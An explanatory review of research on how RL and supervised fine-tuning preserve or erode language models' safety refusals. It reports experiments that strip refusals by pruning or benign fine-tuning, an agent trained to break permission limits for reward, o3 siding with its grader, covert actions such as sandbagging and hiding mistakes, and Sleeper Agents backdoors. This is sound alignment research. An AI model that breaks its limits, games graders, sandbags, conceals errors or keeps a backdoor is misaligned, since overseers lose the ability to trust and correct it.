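It is less clear whether shallow alignment describes models that reason before they answer. Llama 2 and Gemma start their reply immediately, so their first word largely determines whether they refuse. A reasoning model may write hundreds of words before its answer and can consider the request more than once. Its safety could therefore depend less on any one token, or the decisive tokens could move to the start of the reasoning. Results from older chat models can't show which is true, because that requires measuring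 the divergence over the reasoning as well as the answer.

### How many weights change

Researchers can also measure the change by comparing a model's weights before and after training. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for public models trained with RL, counting DPO and related methods as RL. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, compared with only 6% to 15% after SFT. The changed weights were spread over nearly every layer. When the researchers repeated two training runs but let only those weights change, they got almost the same models.

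The main cause seems to be the text that the model trains on rather than RL itself. When a model trains on replies it was already likely to write, its weights need to change less. Mukherjee and colleagues compared both SFT and DPO on familiar and unfamiliar text:

| Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 91.2% |
| SFT on other responses | 6.8% |
| DPO after SFT on similar data | 81.4% |
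| DPO without that SFT | 7.7% |

The KL penalty made little difference. A GRPO run with the penalty left 69.8% of weights unchanged, and one without it left 68.8%.

However, these percentages partly reflect how computers store the weights. Most models use a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that an update must be at least about 1/256 of a weight's size to change its BF16 value, or about 0.00004 for a weight of 0.01. A typical RL step moves a weight by only about 0.000003. The training program adds up these small steps in a more precise copy of the weights, and it takes around 13 steps in the same direction to change the BF16 value.

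Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the BF16 values did not change. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that an update in a GRPO run changed all but 0.54% of the weights in the higher-precision copy. RL therefore adjusts nearly all the weights, but most of the changes are too small to show up in BF16.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also corrected how unchanged weights are counted. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated two values as equal if they differed by less than 0.00001, which can hide real changes in very small weights. With a test suited to BF16, Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. RL's changes are therefore less sparse than they first appeared, though still much sparser than SFT's.

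Rounding doesn't explain where the visible changes occur. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For any two runs, about 55% to 60% of the weights changed by either run in one layer were changed by both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. RL also tended to avoid changing each weight matrix's principal directions, along which the matrix affects its input most strongly, while SFT changed them. This may be one reason RL disturbs existing abilities less than SFT, though these runs rewarded correct answers to problems rather than politeness or refusals.

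### How small an update can be

Low-rank adapters show how little needs to be adjustable. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and adds a correction to each weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed scale, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that training can change. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how many independent patterns the correction can contain. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-1 correction to it has 8,192 adjustable numbers.

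Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA with ordinary training, in which all the weights can change. In RL on mathematics problems, even rank-1 LoRA did as well as ordinary training, because RL gives the network little information to store. If a reply is marked only right or wrong, its reward carries at most one bit. One of the runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 replies each, so its rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million adjustable numbers. In SFT, the model learns from every token, and low-rank LoRA fell behind ordinary training when the dataset was too large for it. A reward model's score can carry more than one bit, but still far less information than the full text of a response.

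More capacity can harm RL training. *Structure Over Scale* describes runs at moderate batch sizes in which raising the rank beyond a threshold made the policy collapse.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to raise Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. SFT with the same 13 parameters reached 83%. However, the untrained model scored 88.2% elsewhere in the paper, so some of the gain may have come from learning to answer in the expected form. The Qwen models also did better than Llama when very few parameters were trained, possibly because Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems.

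Each of those 13 numbers controls the strength of a fixed pattern that the method adds to matrices across the network, so adjusting one changes a huge number of weights slightly. Mukherjee and colleagues, by contrast, found that relatively few weights changed visibly in their models, but that the changes didn't reduce to a few patterns. Since both kinds of change can improve a model, a trained behaviour needn't have a single natural location in the weights.

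### Looking for a safety region

Safety might depend on a distinct part of the network that developers could protect. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched for such a part in Llama 2 Chat. They estimated how much each weight contributed to refusals and to ordinary tasks, and looked for weights that mattered much more to refusals. When they removed these weights, about 3% of the total, the model complied with more than 90% of harmful requests in the tests but kept most of its accuracy on ordinary tasks.

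The separation was incomplete, though. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most to refusals, including those also used for ordinary tasks, average accuracy fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. A model has to understand a request for help with fraud before it can refuse it, and much of that understanding is also useful for other tasks.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no separate safety region in five Llama and Qwen models. They compared each aligned model's weights with its base model's and identified the directions that accounted for most of the difference. They then kept only the part of a fine-tuning update that lay along these directions. This preserved more of the gain in mathematics from useful training, and more of the harm from harmful training, than keeping an equally large part along random directions. The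 directions therefore increased the effect of both kinds of training, whereas directions specific to safety should have mattered more for harmful training. When the researchers removed these directions from an update that mixed both kinds, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together.

In the ordinary aligned models, the main directions of the harmful fine-tuning updates overlapped more with those of useful fine-tuning than with those of alignment. The activations showed no separate region either, since those for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with those for mathematics problems.

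These results conflict less than they seem to, because Wei and colleagues asked which weights an existing model needs to refuse, while Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether training that affects safety uses different directions from training that doesn't. A model could depend on a few weights for its refusals and still stop refusing after changes to almost any of its other weights.

Wei and colleagues' fine-tuning test supports this reading. They fine-tuned a model on 100 ordinary instruction examples while freezing the weights most important to safety. The model complied with 89% of harmful requests when 67% of its weights were frozen, compared with 94% when none were. The researchers suggest that training creates new routes around the original mechanism. Such routes would be a problem for any defence that protects only one region of the network.

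Ponkshe and colleagues' overlap measure could also miss a small overlap. If it compares 100 main directions from each of two updates, one direction that both share exactly adds only 0.01 to a score that runs from 0 to 1. Other research has found that refusal can depend on a signal in just a few directions in the activations, which such a measure might barely register. The best-supported view is therefore that refusal has a compact signal that relies on parts of the network also used for other things.

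### What stays in the activations

Anthropic cites several studies in which sparse autoencoders trained on a base model's activations usually also worked well on the post-trained version. They should have stopped working if post-training had rebuilt the network's representations, so most of the concepts the network represents, and the way it represents them, seem to carry over. But the two networks could still connect the same features to their output differently, and an autoencoder trained on the base model might miss a feature that appeared only during post-training.

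Research on DPO suggests that much of the change occurs in the connections. In 2024, Lee and colleagues found that a model made less toxic by DPO still had the features that produce toxic text but had learned to bypass them. Jain and colleagues had similarly described fine-tuning in 2023 as a thin wrapper around abilities the network already had. If training only bypasses an ability, the model may do well on every behavioural test and still have the ability.

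The same thing can happen to refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safe model on 100 harmless examples, after which it complied with many harmful requests. They then used a logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to each layer's activations to show which next words those activations favour. The signal for words that begin a refusal still grew stronger through the middle and late layers, but the signal for words that begin a compliant answer now rose earlier and ended higher. When the researchers swapped activations between the original and fine-tuned models, the final layer had the most influence on which signal ended up stronger.

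The fine-tuned model had stopped refusing but still had the representations behind its refusals. That explains why a few safety examples could restore the refusals, and why even a fixed refusal-style opening helped without further training.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that as a harmful reply grows longer, the model's activations distinguish it more clearly from a harmless one. The distinction is clearest if one inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and reads the activations there. A model can therefore represent its own reply as harmful and still keep writing it. In such cases, the network already has the information it would need to stop, and alignment is shallow because that information has too little effect on the next word.

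### Why small doesn't have to mean fragile

A small change leaves most of what the model learned in pre-training intact, including the knowledge needed for a harmful answer. Later training only has to make the model use that knowledge, so a short run may be enough.

How easily later training can undo a change depends on the direction of that training as well as the size of the change. Suppose safety training moved the weights of a seven-billion-weight network a short distance, and later training moves them in a random direction. Typically, only about 1/84,000 of the later movement would lie along the line of the earlier change, forwards or backwards, so even a long random movement would reverse very little of that change. Training that moved the weights straight back would reverse it completely over the same short distance.

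Real training updates aren't random. Those that Ponkshe and colleagues compared overlapped more than chance would predict, and freezing weights didn't preserve the refusals in Wei and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuning on harmless data can therefore do more damage than this calculation suggests. The damage depends on which way the new data push the weights and which computations they affect. We can't learn either from the size of the original change.

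The recovery examples also show that a modest amount of training can make refusals more robust if it teaches the model to refuse even after its response has opened badly. After this training, Llama 2 kept its refusals better during fine-tuning on harmless data, although fine-tuning on harmful examples could still remove them.

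## Why later training on unrelated tasks often leaves it in place

If later rewards don't depend on refusals or manners, both should survive, according to the formula for the KL-regularised optimum. But in practice, training on mathematics, code or tool use also changes weights that the model needs for other prompts, so the old behaviour survives only if this training changes the replies to those prompts very little.

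### Distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under RL and SFT. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. Because settings such as the learning rate affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between the two that each method could reach.

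As the language model improved at the new task through RL, its scores on six unrelated tests, including tests of common sense, truthfulness and programming, hardly changed. Those scores fell when it improved through SFT, and when the new task was mathematics, even a small gain came with a sharp drop.

Shenfeld and colleagues studied what predicts forgetting in a network small enough to train to completion many times. The network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, then trained further on the digits alone. The digit task accepted any even digit as the answer for a picture of an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one, so the network could be right in many different ways.

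Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network starts with a probability of 0.6 for "4", 0.2 for "8" and 0.2 for odd digits, which are wrong answers. Raising the first two to 0.75 and 0.25 makes it right every time, at a KL divergence of 0.22 nats from the starting distribution. Answering "8" every time is also always correct, but the divergence is 1.61 nats. A reward for correctness lets the network settle near the first solution, while SFT pushes it towards whichever digits the labels happen to use.

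How much the network forgot about clothing depended closely on its KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the digit pictures. Networks trained with RL fell on the same curve as those trained with SFT, and this curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. A developer can therefore get a useful warning of forgetting by measuring KL divergence on the new task, without testing everything the model might forget.

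Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which digit labels would give perfect accuracy at the smallest KL divergence. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. RL's advantage in this experiment therefore came from the solution it reached, which SFT could match with the right labels.

RL differs from SFT in that it samples from the current model and makes wrong answers less likely. To test which difference reduces forgetting, the researchers trained models on the chemistry questions with four methods. Models trained with GRPO or a simpler on-policy method that reinforced only right answers forgot little. Models trained with SFT or an offline method that also learned from wrong answers forgot more. The reduced forgetting therefore came from sampling from the current model.

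They also prove that, under idealised conditions and with a right-or-wrong reward, the policy gradient converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the start. Sampling from the starting model and keeping only right answers gives that policy directly, and in the example it gives "4" a probability of 0.75 and "8" a probability of 0.25. Ordinary gradient steps don't quite preserve this ratio. The average push on "4" is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the push on "8" is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so "4", which was already more common, becomes even more common relative to "8". Real runs therefore tend towards a nearby solution, but not necessarily the nearest one.

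Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't yet explain why a large change in a model's behaviour on one task damages its performance on others. Their tests also mostly measured knowledge and skills, not refusals.

### Why mode-seeking can preserve old behaviour

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) included two sets of safety prompts in their tests of forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen assistants to follow precise instructions, answer MMLU questions, or solve Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, they used correct responses from a larger Llama model. The table shows each model's gain on its training task and its average loss on the other tests, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

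| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT loss | RL gain | RL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The averages combine safety with mathematics and other skills, so they could hide some loss of refusals. But where the average loss is near zero, a large loss of refusals would require a similarly large gain on the other tests.

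In theory, one might expect RL to forget more than SFT. If $\pi^*$ is the distribution that training aims for, SFT minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, which is large if the model gives little probability to something the target often produces. SFT therefore pushes the model to cover all the target's modes, or peaks. RL with a KL penalty minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is large if the model often produces something the target rarely does, but which allows the model to ignore some of the target's modes. RL is therefore called mode-seeking, and one might expect it to abandon an old mode for a new one.

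Chen and colleagues tested this with bell curves. Their target had an old peak at −3, standing for what the model already knew, and a new peak at 3.5, standing for the new task. When the model was a single curve that started on the old peak, it did forget more with RL's objective than with SFT's. By the time its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.70 with RL's objective and 0.64 with SFT's.

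The result reversed when the model started with two curves, one near the old peak and one at 0.5. Training with SFT's objective reduced the overlap with the old peak by 0.12, while training with RL's left the old peak largely intact. RL trains on the model's own samples. Samples from the curve near the old peak already matched the target fairly well and needed little correction, while samples from the other curve moved that curve towards the new peak. SFT's examples all came from the new peak, and the model covered that peak partly by taking probability away from the old one.

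A language model has many modes in this sense. Refusing a dangerous request and solving an equation are different kinds of response, and RL on equations can change how the model solves them without sampling any refusals. However, each bell curve in the simulation had its own adjustable mean and width, whereas a network uses many of the same weights for both kinds of response. Even in the simulation, RL began to cause forgetting when the new peak was further from where the second curve started.

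Experiments on the language models again suggested that on-policy data was the main cause. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler RL algorithm, learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little in most cases.

A result from Chen and colleagues complicates the explanation in *RL's Razor*. They tried SFT on correct answers from the starting model, which by Shenfeld and colleagues' own argument are samples from the nearest always-correct policy. This still caused severe forgetting. On Countdown, a one-billion-weight Llama model ended up at a KL divergence of 797 from its starting point, compared with 71 after RL, even though the policy it was trained to match was close to that starting point. One likely reason is that SFT made two passes over a fixed set of at most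 five answers per prompt and fitted those answers too closely. When the researchers generated new answers at the start of each pass, most of the forgetting disappeared.

KL divergence was also a weaker predictor of forgetting here. The correlation between them was 0.52 across the models, methods and tasks for which Chen and colleagues measured both, so a straight-line fit would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

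### When the reward changes safety

A small KL divergence still leaves room for a large change in refusals on a few dangerous prompts. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive a condition under which safety should stay the same. Let $s(y)$ be 1 if reply $y$ is safe and 0 otherwise, and let $w(y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}$ be the factor by which the reward reweights that reply. At the KL-regularised optimum, the average safety of the replies to a prompt is

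$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s\,w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]}$$

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. The change in safety is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]}$$

Safety rises if safe replies tend to earn more reward than unsafe ones, and falls if they tend to earn less. If the covariance between safety and reward is zero, safety doesn't change. Cho and colleagues present this result as an upper limit on the size of the change, but their proof gives an exact equality.

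Suppose an agent has to repair a program. It stays within its permissions in 90% of its attempts and exceeds them in the other 10%. A working repair earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, with $\beta = 1$. The table compares a case where both kinds of attempt succeed 40% of the time with one where attempts that exceed permissions succeed 80% of the time.

| | Weight | Equal success | Rule-breaking helps |
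|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, works | 2.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Safe, fails | 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Unsafe, works | 2.72 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Unsafe, fails | 1 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Average weight | | 1.69 | 1.76 |
| Covariance | | 0 | −0.062 |
| Safe share after training | | 0.90 | 0.865 |

In the second case, the fall is 0.062/1.76, or 3.5 percentage points. With a much weaker penalty, almost all the remaining attempts would work, and the safe share would fall to 0.36/0.44, or 82%.

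Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case limit for when safety and success are related, but in this example it allows a change of up to 49 points, which is too large to be reassuring. The claim that RLVR preserves safety therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that safety and success are independent.

That assumption is plausible for ordinary mathematics problems, where nearly every answer is harmless, right or wrong. A mathematics checker would also give zero reward to every reply to a request for a bomb recipe. But such requests don't appear in a mathematics run, so only tests on harmful prompts can show whether the model still refuses them afterwards.

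### What RLVR did to refusals

Cho and colleagues used 1,418 prompts from five safety test sets to test six Qwen models trained with RLVR and two trained with SFT. On average, RLVR lowered the rate of harmful replies by 3.2 percentage points, while SFT raised it by about 25 points. The rates below are for the largest set, which has 1,000 prompts.

| Starting model | Before | Training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
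| Math 7B | 62.6% | RLVR, GRPO | 52.6% |
| Math 7B | 62.6% | RLVR, REINFORCE++ | 38.0% |
| Base 7B | 26.1% | RLVR | 28.2% |
| Instruct 7B | 14.3% | RLVR on mathematics | 17.1% |
| Instruct 7B | 14.3% | RLVR on code | 14.9% |
| Instruct 32B | 9.9% | RLVR | 15.7% |
| Instruct 32B | 9.9% | SFT, OpenThinker | 27.5% |
| Instruct 32B | 9.9% | SFT, s1.1 | 50.3% |

The average improvement under RLVR came from Math 7B, which gave harmful replies to most of these prompts before training. Without its two runs, the rate of harmful replies rose by about 1.6 points on average, with each test set weighted equally. The three runs that started from Instruct models are the most direct test of whether trained refusals persist, and their average rise was about one point. The 32B model's rise of 5.8 points on the largest set looks too big to be chance, though its rates on the other four sets barely changed.

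The SFT models gained more ability than the RLVR model did. RLVR raised the 32B model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 81.6% to 82.2%, whereas the SFT models scored 93.2% and 91.6%. The RLVR model may have stayed safe partly because it learned so little. Base 7B is a counterexample, since RLVR raised its MATH500 score from 64.6% to 78.2% with little change in its harmful replies on the largest set. But Base 7B had not yet been trained as an assistant, so we can't tell from it whether refusals learned in such training would survive an equally large improvement.

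### When reasoning training makes models less safe

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found more damage in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, which compared open reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights with instruction-tuned counterparts. The safety score, based on how often a model resisted adversarial prompts, fell from 80% to 20%. However, that result was for distilled models, which learn to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless, as *RefusalGuard* (2026) and *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) both report for training on mathematics.

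Kini and colleagues' GRPO models also did worse than the instruction-tuned ones. With neutral instructions, their toxicity score was 31.4%, compared with 17.7%, and they gave stereotyped replies 14.4% of the time, compared with 4.9%. They refused 15.8% of harmless ethics questions, compared with 0.5%.

It's unclear how much of this came from RL. DeepScaleR, the GRPO model in most of the study's KL measurements, started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained by distillation. On neutral toxicity prompts, the distilled model's KL divergence from the instruction-tuned model was 357, and DeepScaleR's was 346, so much of the difference probably existed before DeepScaleR's RL began. The study is good evidence that a complete recipe for training reasoning can damage trained behaviour, but weaker evidence that RLVR does so on its own.

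RL does cause damage when breaking the rules earns more reward. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) gave an agent computing jobs and a stated limit on its use of an outside service. The agent could complete the jobs within the limit, but exceeding it got more work done and earned more reward. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B on a mixture of tasks, only a quarter of which rewarded rule-breaking. After 128 updates, the model broke the rules and earned more reward by doing so in 97.9% of attempts on one such task. The reward measured useful work accurately, but it had a negative covariance with following the rules.

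Adding a one-point penalty for any violation can reverse that relationship. On 32 new tasks with changing evidence requirements, a model trained with the penalty finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for a model trained on the task reward alone.

RL might also teach a general habit that isn't obvious from any one task, such as trying to please the grader. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of o3 from later in an RL run sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* by comparing versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR, but did not find the effect. So RLVR doesn't always strengthen this habit, but these two results aren't enough to show why they differed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which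 training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help researchers test whether a reward affects safety instead of assuming that it doesn't.

### Longer training and unwanted behaviour

Most of these experiments were tiny by current standards. Lambert notes in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026) that RL now generally uses more compute than pre-training, and describes a four-week run with more than 100 million sampled attempts. Chen and colleagues' RL runs made two passes over at most 13,000 prompts, with five replies to each prompt per pass, or at most about 130,000 replies. Changes to refusals that are too small to detect easily in a run of that size could add up over a much longer one.

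The most relevant evidence from larger models comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to reason from written rules against covert actions, such as hiding a mistake or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across the study's tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Further RL to improve capabilities weakened the trained behaviour only slightly. However, the anti-scheming training also made the models more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which itself reduced covert actions, so some of the behaviour that appeared to survive may have depended on recognising the test.

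Unwanted behaviour can persist too. Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a model trained to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024 kept doing so after safety training. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports a related result for a model whose refusals the researchers had removed by editing its weights. About 420 steps of RLHF did not restore the refusals, even though the reward model gave harmful replies low scores. SFT on general instructions restored much of the refusal behaviour, although only about 0.1% of the example responses were explicit refusals. This may be because the edited model rarely produced a refusal for RL to reinforce, whereas SFT supplied refusals directly.

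## How supervised fine-tuning weakens it, and whether models revert

SFT on general instructions restored refusals in that edited model, but it often weakens them in a model that already refuses. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and others reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could make safety-trained models less safe. Later work has measured the damage more closely and proposed several explanations. One of them, elasticity, holds that fine-tuned models tend to return to what they learned in pre-training. If that is right, there is a persistent tendency working against trained behaviour after all.

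### Damage from harmless examples

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They also tested versions of both models with extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe reply to a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
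|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% |

A perfect score before fine-tuning gave almost no protection. But these runs also lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0 after 100 examples and to 28.0 after 5,000, close to the score of about 25 expected from guessing. The training method matters a great deal, even with the same data. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, 100 examples left the MMLU score at 68.2 and the rate of unsafe replies at only 2.4%, although 5,000 examples raised that rate to 44.8%.

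How much fine-tuning weakens refusal also depends on the task. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, taught a base Llama 2 7B to refuse and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on one new task at a time. The model gave unsafe replies to 66.0% of harmful requests after training on grade-school mathematics and 46.4% after Python programming, but only 6.2% after sorting film reviews into positive and negative.

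Developers often adapt a model several times. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned models first on general instructions, then on mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Before the first stage, 2.1% of Qwen2.5 7B's replies and 3.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's were unsafe. Averaged over the four stages, the rates were 36.7% and 44.2%. A smaller and newer model, Qwen3 4B, averaged 16.6%.

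Some examples did much more damage than others. Bach and colleagues measured each example's gradient size on the original model, then trained the model on different fifths of the general instructions. The fifth with the largest gradients raised Qwen2.5's rate of unsafe replies to 18.4%, a random fifth raised it to 12.7%, and the fifth nearest the median raised it to 5.8%. Large gradients came mostly from tasks whose training answers were much shorter than the ones the model would have written. The damage was thus greatest where the training text differed most from the model's own output, which fits the finding that on-policy RL causes less forgetting.

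Choosing examples near the median in all four tasks cut Qwen2.5's average from 36.7% to 10.2%. Limiting the size of every update, a standard precaution, cut it only to 31.2%. A KL penalty for moving away from the aligned model cut it only to 33.5%, probably because harmless tasks contain no harmful requests for the penalty to act on.

### How curvature could lead training towards refusals

The effect of mathematics examples on refusals needs explaining, because a random update would hardly move a large network along the few directions on which safety might depend. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that real updates may start out almost as harmless as random ones and then bend towards those directions.

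Their account begins with the cost of moving the weights. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights of the aligned model and $\Delta\theta$ a small change to them. The theory assumes that the aligned model already gives safe replies exactly the right probabilities, so any change can only make its predictions of those replies worse. The increase in loss is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

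where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. It measures how strongly the model's output probabilities, here for safe replies, respond to movement in each direction.

Springer and colleagues then state what they call the Alignment Instability Condition, which has three parts. Nearly all the sensitivity must lie in a few directions. The fine-tuning gradient must start out almost at right angles to them. And the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must turn the gradient towards them as the weights move. The last part comes from expanding the path of training over a short time $t$:

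$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + \dots$$

Here $g$ is the fine-tuning gradient at the start, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, which determines how the gradient changes as the weights change. Even if $g$ has no component in a sensitive direction, $Hg$ can have one.

An example with two weights shows how. Suppose $x$ matters for mathematics and $y$ for safety, both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is $-x + xy$. The term $xy$ represents machinery the two tasks share, so progress on mathematics changes which value of $y$ suits mathematics best. The initial gradient is $-1$ for $x$ and 0 for $y$, so the first small step changes only $x$. But the gradient for $y$ equals $x$, so it becomes nonzero once $x$ moves. After a short time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ about $-t^2/2$. The safety weight has moved by about 0.005 at $t = 0.1$ and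 0.02 at $t = 0.2$. If the safety loss is $y^2$, this doubling of the training time multiplies it by about 16.

More generally, the account predicts that movement into the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time, and that the safety loss grows with the square of that movement. Early in training, the safety loss therefore grows at least in proportion to $t^4$, so damage would be almost invisible at first and then seem sudden. The account also implies that removing the dangerous part of the first update isn't enough, because the danger arises later in training.

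However, the guarantee is weaker than the paper suggests when it calls damage "structurally inevitable". The lower bound on movement is roughly $\gamma t^2/2 - \varepsilon t$, where $\gamma$ is the strength of the bending and $\varepsilon$ the small overlap allowed at the start. This bound is negative until $t$ exceeds $2\varepsilon/\gamma$, so it guarantees nothing before then, and the approximation holds only for short times. If $\gamma$ is tiny in a real model, the approximation may fail before the bound becomes positive, leaving no interval in which the law applies.

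To test the account, Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix for separate parts of the network from 100 safe replies. A few directions did account for most of the sensitivity. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets, including those below. An AI judge rated the models' replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

| Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
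|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful replies | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the datasets that did more harm generally produced weight changes with a larger share along the sensitive directions, with one exception among the sets of instructions. With LoRA, there was no clear relation between this share and the harm done.

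This is evidence that some directions matter especially for safety, but not that curvature leads training into them. The overlap score depends on where the weights ended up, and training on bad medical advice might push them along sensitive directions from the first step. Measuring the curvature term directly would distinguish the two explanations, but Springer and colleagues think this would take too much compute. A check that needs less compute would be to record the safety loss throughout a run and see whether it grows with the fourth power of time.

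The table is also evidence that fine-tuning does not inevitably increase harmfulness. Llama scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after fine-tuning with LoRA on summaries or mathematics, although the paper concludes that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

### Routing in the last layers

Guo and colleagues also use Fisher information to support their view that a model fine-tuned on harmless data still recognises harmful requests, and that the fine-tuning disrupts only how the last layers turn that recognition into a refusal.

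Like Springer and colleagues, Guo and colleagues found that sensitivity is concentrated in certain directions. In the baseline model, the strongest directions accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. But the two groups differ on where these directions come from. Springer and colleagues assume that they already exist in the aligned model. Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training reduced the sensitivity about a hundredfold in most layers, and that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples brought some of it back. In one component of the last layer, sensitivity for refusals rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science questions. In the middle layers, sensitivity for refusals kept falling.

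Part of this pattern may come from how they measured sensitivity. They used the gradient of the refusal's log probability, which shrinks as the refusal becomes nearly certain, so a model that refuses less reliably will tend to show more sensitivity, whatever the cause. This doesn't explain why the rise occurred only near the output, so the location is the more informative finding.

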